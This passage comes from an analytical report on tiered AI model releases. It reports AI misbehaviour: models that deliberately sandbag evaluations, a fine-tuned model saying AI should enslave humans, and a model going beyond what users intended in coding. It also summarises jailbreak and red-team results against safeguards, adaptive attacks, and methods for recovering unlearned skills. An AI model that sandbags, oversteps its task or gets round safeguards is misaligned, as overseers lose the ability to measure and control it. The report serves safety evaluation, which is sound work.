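Mitra ran only three searches per model and claims no statistical significance, but the study does show a problem with counting refusals. Between 14% and 52% of the replayed attacks avoided a refusal, yet most of the resulting answers were harmless. Chang and colleagues also counted every non-refusal as a failure, so their correlations measure how similarly two models refuse. The models' agreement in giving harmful help could be higher or lower.

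### Training that changes more than the developer intended

Post-training in one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

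That control experiment is relevant to both kinds of sibling. A permissive version for vetted defenders learns to write exploits, which resembles the harmful training set, but presumably for people who openly ask for them, as in the harmless set. A public version that learns to refuse security work openly should also be safe from this effect. Training it to secretly give worse answers would be more worrying, because the assistant in those examples would be deceiving the user. Outsiders rarely see the training examples, so they can't tell which case applies without testing behaviour outside the security domain.

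Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes acquired the preference for cats.

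Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if teacher and student start with the same weights, then, under suitable conditions, a training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. The student can therefore pick up traits that are unrelated to that output. This explanation doesn't apply to a student that starts with different weights.

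Later work agrees only partly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

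*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher's and student's base models had in common. In small Pythia models, 97% of students trained on number sequences from a teacher with the same base favoured the target animal more than any control student did. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two base models had different starting weights and read their pretraining text in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points. The preference could therefore pass between models without a shared base, but the effect was usually far weaker.

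A shared base mattered less under another training method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the different model than from a teacher with its own base. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences, so the effect sizes may not apply to commercial models.

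This effect arises when a developer uses one sibling's output to train the other, not when the two are trained separately. Developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, and the effect could then undermine an attempt to keep a skill out of the public version. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered general instructions, and a student with the same base trained on those answers. The student's letter counting improved by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A student built on a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control.

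Suppose a developer removes everything about security from a withheld model's answers, then uses the rest to train a public model built on the same base. The letter-counting result gives some reason to think the public model could still learn part of the withheld model's security skill. Writing exploits is much more complex than counting letters and might not transfer this way, but filtering the training data is a weak reason to skip a capability test of the public version.

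Testing the withheld model more thoroughly wouldn't settle whether the public version fails in the same ways either. Tang and colleagues trained some teacher models on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference when tested, but the teachers that had seen it at the beginning passed on much less of it.

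### OpenAI's permissive cyber models

OpenAI released its first specialised version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026 and has released one with each new generation since. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with classifiers that block less, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has further training. In OpenAI's demonstration, the default version would not write an exploit for a published vulnerability. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote it but declined to run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it.

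OpenAI said in May that it had trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. If so, capability results for the public model would have been a fair guide to the restricted one. Within seven weeks, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The update kept the same product name, so the name alone did not show that the public model's results had become a worse guide.

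Refusal behaviour can be mostly in a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests, and only 2.0% when the safeguards around the model were removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, completed 95.0%. The external safeguards therefore explain only half a percentage point of the difference between these two models, whereas external classifiers explain nearly all of the difference in cyber work between Fable and Mythos. A refusal rate measured on Sol would be almost useless for predicting that of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

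Each model also did better than the other on some tests, so neither model's scores can serve as an upper limit for the other's. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on ExploitGym. Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench, the test of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, under the usual limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when both models had 600.

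Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI evaluated the model's most advanced cyber capabilities instead of relying on Sol's danger rating. It concluded that the model, like Sol, reached the "High" threshold in the company's risk framework but not "Critical", the top level. This was the right test to repeat, because the extra training was meant to change those skills. The announcement gave no results for biology, AI self-improvement or the model's general behaviour, though OpenAI promised to publish a system card with further evaluations later. Until then, outside readers had to rely on Sol's results for everything except cybersecurity.

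General behaviour is the most worrying of these gaps. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming work, though the rates were low. A version of the model with the same tendency and far fewer refusals could do more damage when it oversteps, and its extra training could have strengthened or weakened the tendency. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misalignment as well as misuse, and said it was prioritising alignment training and testing for upcoming releases in the programme.

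OpenAI has repeated a much broader set of tests for another model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations, deception of users and respect for warnings. One test checks whether the model exploits a planted temptation while working on hard ExploitGym problems. This test would be just as useful for a permissive cyber model, which is used mainly for problems of that kind.

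In August, OpenAI also released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while the July versions stayed in use in some products. It treated the new versions as High in cybersecurity and biology and kept the safeguards described in the original system card. Carrying over a cautious rating like this is fairly safe, because the only harm from a mistake would be unnecessary safeguards. If OpenAI had carried over Sol's "not Critical" rating to GPT-5.6-Cyber without testing and the rating was wrong, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have had too few safeguards.

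OpenAI gave its next generation a higher cyber rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Cyber, its security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have the model at first.

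OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a separate system card and describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is a change in behaviour as well as skill, and could make the restricted version better than Astra at respecting limits during security work. Someone who tested only Astra might then overestimate how often GPT‑6 Cyber exceeds that scope and underestimate what it is capable of when it does.

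## If a capability was trained out of the public version, how much of it can be recovered?

OpenAI added security skills to the versions it reserves for vetted users. A developer can instead keep a dangerous skill out of the public version's weights. This could protect better than Fable's classifiers, because an attacker who got past a filter still couldn't use the skill. But training may only suppress the skill rather than remove it.

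A skill is absent if the weights do not contain what the task requires, so the model would have to learn it from scratch. It is suppressed if the weights still contain it but later training keeps the model from using it. A low score could mean either. Someone who never learned French and someone who has promised not to speak it will both fail an oral exam, and telling them apart takes further effort, such as a week of lessons.

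Many real cases lie in between, so researchers measure how much effort it takes to bring a skill back, and whether that is less than it takes to teach the skill to a model that never had it.

### Measuring what comes back

In the usual test, an evaluator has a fixed budget of prompts, training examples or training steps, and measures how much of the lost score returns:

recovered share = (score after elicitation − score before) ÷ (original score − score before)

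A share of 0 means none of the lost capability was recovered, and 1 means the model is as good at the task as it was before the developer intervened.

In the earlier invented example of the company with the electronic locks, the partner version opens 40 of 50 locks, or 80%. The company trains the skill out of the public version, which then opens 5, or 10%. An evaluator trains that version on 100 worked examples involving other locks, and it then opens 33 of the original 50, or 66%. The recovered share is (66 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 0.8.

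To check whether the 100 examples taught the public version to open locks from scratch, the evaluator gives the same training to a similar model that never saw any material about locks. This comparison model also starts at 10% but reaches only 24%, a share of 0.2. The same training raised the public version's score four times as much, probably because most of the skill was still there. If the public version had also stopped at 24%, the evaluator could have called the skill absent, at least when training is limited to 100 examples.

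The measure becomes unstable when the developer's intervention had little effect. If the model opens only two fewer of the 50 locks after the intervention, regaining one of them gives a share of 0.5. The share can also exceed 1, because enough further training may make the public version better at opening locks than the partner version.

### Skills that later training hides

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the models' full performance with the password.

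A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore full performance. Training on one locked skill also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) still often worked, but less reliably. The developer of a tiered release can use its withheld model to write the demonstrations, while an outside evaluator may have nobody skilled enough to write them.

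The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the same problem through a contest between two teams. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance.

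That training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The comparison model in the locks example solves this problem. For a safety decision, though, the cause of the improvement may not matter much. If one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous skill, the developer has to plan for that skill whether the model already had it or learned it from the demonstration.

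In both experiments, the researchers taught models to hide a skill, whereas unlearning methods try to erase it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues, introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text while leaving its processing of other text mostly unchanged. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model lost only about one point on a test of general knowledge.

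Later in 2024, Łucki, Wei, Huang and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the knowledge. Judging from those scores, RMU had seemed to remove most of it. Ten examples unrelated to biology could not have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a similar check. They trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

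That figure is a share of the model's original accuracy, so it includes accuracy that unlearning never removed. The recovered share counts only the lost accuracy that returned. If a model scored 80% originally, fell to 30% after unlearning, and then returned to 70.4%, it would have 88% of its original accuracy but a recovered share of 0.81. Both measures support the same conclusion. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when researchers test it on facts they added by fine-tuning shortly beforehand. Such tests may overstate how robustly a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

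*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks that change only the model's input with six that tamper with its weights or internal activations. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. The success rate of tampering also gave a conservative estimate of how well new input attacks would work. A developer can therefore test a version by tampering with it even if it never intends to publish the weights, and if tampering recovers little, prompting probably will too.

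Some researchers have tried to make suppression withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained safeguards against simulated tampering and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. A finding that almost none of the capability can be recovered is therefore convincing only if several different attacks have failed.

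### Removing the material before the model learns it

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, which took less than 1% as much computation as training.

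The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training defences, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This is roughly how a model should behave if the knowledge is absent, because further training then has to teach the subject, which takes a lot of text.

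*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which the developer trains a model so that knowledge of one subject collects in a designated part of the weights, then deletes that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU.

Filtering training data may become more effective in larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training text. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation 7,000-fold would have. These models were far smaller than commercial ones.

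O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model, without any further training, could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that the model found with a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so it protects best when the missing facts are hard to find. A test without internet access could therefore make the public version look safer than it is in a product with search.

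Filtering also does not teach a model to refuse. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on differently prepared data. Each version responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration, an edit made while the model runs, without further training, that suppresses the internal signal linked to refusing.

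The version trained only on filtered text refused fewer harmful requests after the edit. A version whose training data also included unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones also refused fewer, although it had refused the most before the edit. The version that combined filtering and rewriting with harmfulness labels and examples of refusal hardly changed. Among the ordinary models that Agnihotri and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none.

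However, a model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily recovered a skill. If it lacks the knowledge to help, its answer will be useless, and the study counted refusals without measuring how useful the answers were. Its findings therefore don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*. They do show that filtering can't replace refusal training, since even a well-filtered model will retain some knowledge that its developer wants it to withhold.

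Most of this evidence concerns factual knowledge, especially in biology. Cyber skills are harder to filter out. A model cannot easily work out an unfamiliar laboratory protocol from general biology. But an exploit is a program, so a model that can read code well, run it and learn from errors already has much of what it needs to write one. Claude Opus 5 became good at finding vulnerabilities without cyber training, but it is weak at turning them into attacks, which suggests that leaving out the training may have kept it from acquiring part of the skill.

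### How bad an attacker could make it

The recovered share measures a weakened model against its own earlier capability. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer also needs to know how dangerous someone could make the model by recovering old skills or teaching it new ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss that year.

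Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a checkable answer. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. gpt-oss may have raised biological capability slightly compared with other open-weight models.

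Unlike in the usual recovery test, the attacker in this test can use web search and can continue after regaining the original score. The test also doesn't require deciding whether a skill was absent or suppressed. But it measures only what OpenAI's researchers could do with the methods of 2025. Outsiders can keep working on published weights for years, using better methods and training examples from newer models.

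### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, after trying to reduce the model's cyber skills during training. ITPro reported that the company singled out advanced software engineering as an area of improvement over Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although it was more capable overall.

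A successful reduction could explain why programming improved while hacking stayed the same. But the same result would appear if the attempted reduction did nothing and Anthropic's other improvements happened not to help with cyber tasks. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction.

Mythos Preview can't fill that role because it is more capable than Opus 4.7 in general. It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Some or all of that gap would probably exist even if Anthropic had made no effort to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills. An evaluator who used Mythos Preview's score as the "original score" in the recovery formula might therefore wrongly conclude that Opus 4.7's lost capability was unrecoverable, because the model failed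 to reach a level it never had.

These scores also don't show how easily the skill would return. A recovery test would give Opus 4.7 a fixed amount of training on security tasks and measure whether it improved faster than a comparable model that had never had the skill. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include such a result or explain how the company reduced the skill. Outsiders can't run the test because they don't have the weights. The scores are therefore much weaker evidence of what the weights contain than of how Opus 4.7 performs as Anthropic serves it.

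This uncertainty poses less risk than it would for an open-weight model. Anthropic also uses classifiers to block high-risk security requests to Opus 4.7, and it can change the classifiers or withdraw the model. If someone stole the weights, both protections would be gone, and the lack of a recovery test would matter a great deal.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the comparison that is missing for Opus 4.7. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October release as a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, with far more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between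 pretraining and post-training.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It also tested a version it had trained without these cuts, which is in effect the withheld model. The released K3.1 Pro is the public version.

The company's own test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it succeeds if it can run code of its choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores below. The last column shows how many successes would produce each score on a 21-task test.

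| Model | Tasks solved | Successes, if there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |

The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks. If that is the true number, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be luck. A test several times as large could produce the same percentages and would make the difference more convincing. Maier concludes that removing the data had a measurable but limited effect. Any effect was limited, but with so few tasks it is hard to be sure there was one.

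Even if the 9.5-point reduction is real, most of the improvement evidently came from general training in programming and in completing long tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3 with the security material and 47.7 points higher without it, or about five-sixths as much. K3's score of 33.3% was therefore a poor guide to how well someone could make it perform by training its weights further, even without any material about hacking.

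This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining, whereas K3.1 Pro began with K3's weights and so kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The subjects also differ, since general programming teaches much of what an exploit writer needs. Moonshot's experiment shows that filtering late in training did little to remove this skill, but it doesn't show what a model pretrained without any security material could do.

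Government testers found a similarly large improvement over K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that a joint British and American assessment in July gave K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges, and neither model completed the hardest one.

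Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It argued that open models also help defenders, including those who maintain old, neglected software. AISI's result is compatible with that aim, because Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5 by then. But six months after Anthropic restricted this level of ability to selected partners, anyone with enough hardware could download a comparable model despite Moonshot's cuts.

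A recovery test on Moonshot's benchmark would reveal little because there is little to recover. A more useful experiment would follow OpenAI's approach with gpt-oss by training the released weights as intensively as possible on security tasks and measuring the result on a larger, harder test. The uncut version's 90.5% would not be an upper limit, since Moonshot did not try to make that version as good at hacking as possible.

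### What prompts, fine-tuning and the weights each allow

People who can only send prompts, as is the case for the public with Opus 4.7, recover the least, and their results are the hardest to predict. AISI's blue team found prompting unreliable even for abilities that one training example could restore. But prompting sometimes works. Łucki and colleagues got past unlearning by carefully adapting jailbreaks that earlier researchers had thought ineffective. Where filtering has removed facts, users can supply them or let the model search for them. An evaluator who has tried only prompts should therefore report what those prompts recovered, without concluding that the model can do no more.

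Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which this kind of access was enough to remove a closed model's safety training. The provider can examine customers' data and close their accounts, but screening for dangerous material may not be enough. The same paper cites work by Qi and colleagues in which harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU with ten unrelated examples, but they had the weights, so a service that limits how customers train might be harder to exploit. A developer that offers fine-tuning should test the public version after fine-tuning it through the same service.

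People who hold the weights can do all of this without supervision, and can also edit the model's internal activations. They can try repeatedly, keep the best result and share it. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute. That was the price of removing refusals from a model that already had the underlying abilities. Teaching a skill that filtering kept out should cost far more, judging by the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

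Toh and Jain conclude from results like these that an evaluation of published weights does not apply to modified copies made by others. This is true of an ordinary evaluation, which tests the model only as released, but too strong for one that includes determined fine-tuning, because the developer has then tested the kind of copy an attacker would make. The resulting estimate of the danger is provisional, since later attacks may exceed it.

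Retraining K3.1 Pro takes much more hardware than retraining the Llama model that Lermen and colleagues modified, because it has 40 times as many parameters (2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page). That will deter many individuals, but probably not a well-funded group. Someone who wants K3.1 Pro's existing hacking ability doesn't need to retrain it, since the released version already solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

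## How hard is it to reach the withheld capabilities through the public version?

Unlike Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Fable 5's can't be downloaded, so an attacker has to either steal the weights or go through Anthropic's service. Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the two have the same worst case, and Fable 5's safety depends on its safeguards.

Testing how hard it is to get past Fable's safeguards requires attacking them, because capability tests of Mythos 5 indicate only what a successful attacker would gain. In its launch post, Anthropic said it expected determined attackers, since criminals could make money from Mythos-level abilities.

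A jailbreak may get an answer to one question and still fail during the long series of actions that a real attack needs. Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one cyber task, from universal ones. In its June system card, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

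### Attacks on Fable 5

AISI tested the launch version of the safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but the model did not reliably complete long tasks. AISI was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. The safeguards therefore lasted far less than "several days" on single questions, and AISI's testing was too short to show whether they would last that long on full tasks.

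Anthropic also ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan, paying people for successful jailbreaks. In the public competition, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. The roughly 1,000 hours of testing in that competition produced no universal jailbreak, but participants found two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks. Only a smaller, private competition used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

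So the 1,000 hours are evidence about Fable 5 only if the result transfers from Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same, but the probe reads a model's internal activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8, and the two probes could miss different things. Participants in both competitions also had no API access to automate their attacks and couldn't go back a step after a block, so a real attacker would have had an easier time.

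Most of the hired testers attacked a similar version of Opus 4.8. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware from it and failed, and another firm, ALICE, completed none of its tasks. Trajectory Labs exploited a Firefox vulnerability, using an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards and then spent five days adapting to the launch version. A skilled team that already had a promising approach could therefore get at least one serious result in about a working week.

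Anthropic's internal test gives the clearest comparison between models because it used the same attacker against every model. The attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short cyber task, and it could retry after a block. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5.

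Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. An attacker who succeeds has therefore only gotten Fable to do something that an older public model could also do. The tests measure how often Fable's safeguards fail, but not how much of Mythos 5's extra ability an attacker can use when they fail.

### Attacks on Fable 5.1

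Hired testers at Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 itself, which removes the doubt about Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's September card, they spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was work its policy allows. Six others produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little, but it presents this as an expectation, not a test result. Running the second model alone on the same four tasks would show whether Fable 5.1 made a difference.

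10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers could help both attackers and defenders. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In Anthropic's updated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

### What a run of failures can show

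Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well once n reaches a few dozen. When some attempts succeed, a similar calculation gives a higher bound.

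| Test | Attempts | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | 6,700 | 0 | 0.045% |
| Gray Swan, harmful questions, Fable 5.1 | 100 | 0 | 3% |
| Gray Swan, dual-use questions, Fable 5.1 | 100 | 2 | 6.2% |

These bounds are less reassuring than they look. At a success rate of 0.15% per attempt, someone who made 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many attempts the testers make, if all of them fail, the result still can't rule out that an attacker who makes the same number will probably succeed.

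The attempts were also far from independent. One team's 6,700 prompts came from the same people and ideas, and if an idea doesn't work, thousands of variations on it may fail together. Counting teams instead of prompts might be fairer. If two teams fail and teams are independent, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the chance that the next team succeeds, which rules out very little.

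Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because their chance of success changes as they learn. AISI's jailbreak worked only on single questions at first and on some longer tasks two days later. A count of failures from the first morning would have given a low upper bound on the success rate just before the attack started working. After one success, the attacker can reuse the method, and the success rate may jump from near zero to near one.

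Independent tests indicate that adaptive attacks work far better than fixed ones against Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested the model on 7,826 harmful requests of many kinds. Fixed attacks succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%, while the most effective adaptive attack succeeded on 5.0% of the requests, a rate about 140 times as high. An estimate based on the fixed attacks alone would have understated Fable 5's weakness by that factor.

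Franco also found that attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 (8.2% compared with 2.7% on the attacks that both faced), although the second round used a different attacking model. This can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that the two are about equally robust, because Anthropic tested only cyber tasks, and in Franco's study requests to develop exploits almost never succeeded against either model.

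If attackers can adapt, the time a skilled attacker needs to succeed once is more informative than the number of failed attempts. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. These times are still hard to compare across products. AISI warned that the time it took on Fable 5 did not measure the model's relative robustness, because AISI was adapting its methods to long tasks during the testing.

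### The suspension of June 2026

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials with a report about Fable 5 on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when the model had been public for two days. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions.

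The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

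The order covered the withheld version, Mythos 5, even though the complaint was about the safeguards on the public version, Fable 5. A flaw in those safeguards gives Mythos 5's partners no new capabilities, since they already have what the safeguards block. Mythos 5 also returned first. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

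Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model's output isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. As broader evidence, Anthropic cited researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, who tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

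### How serious was the bypass?

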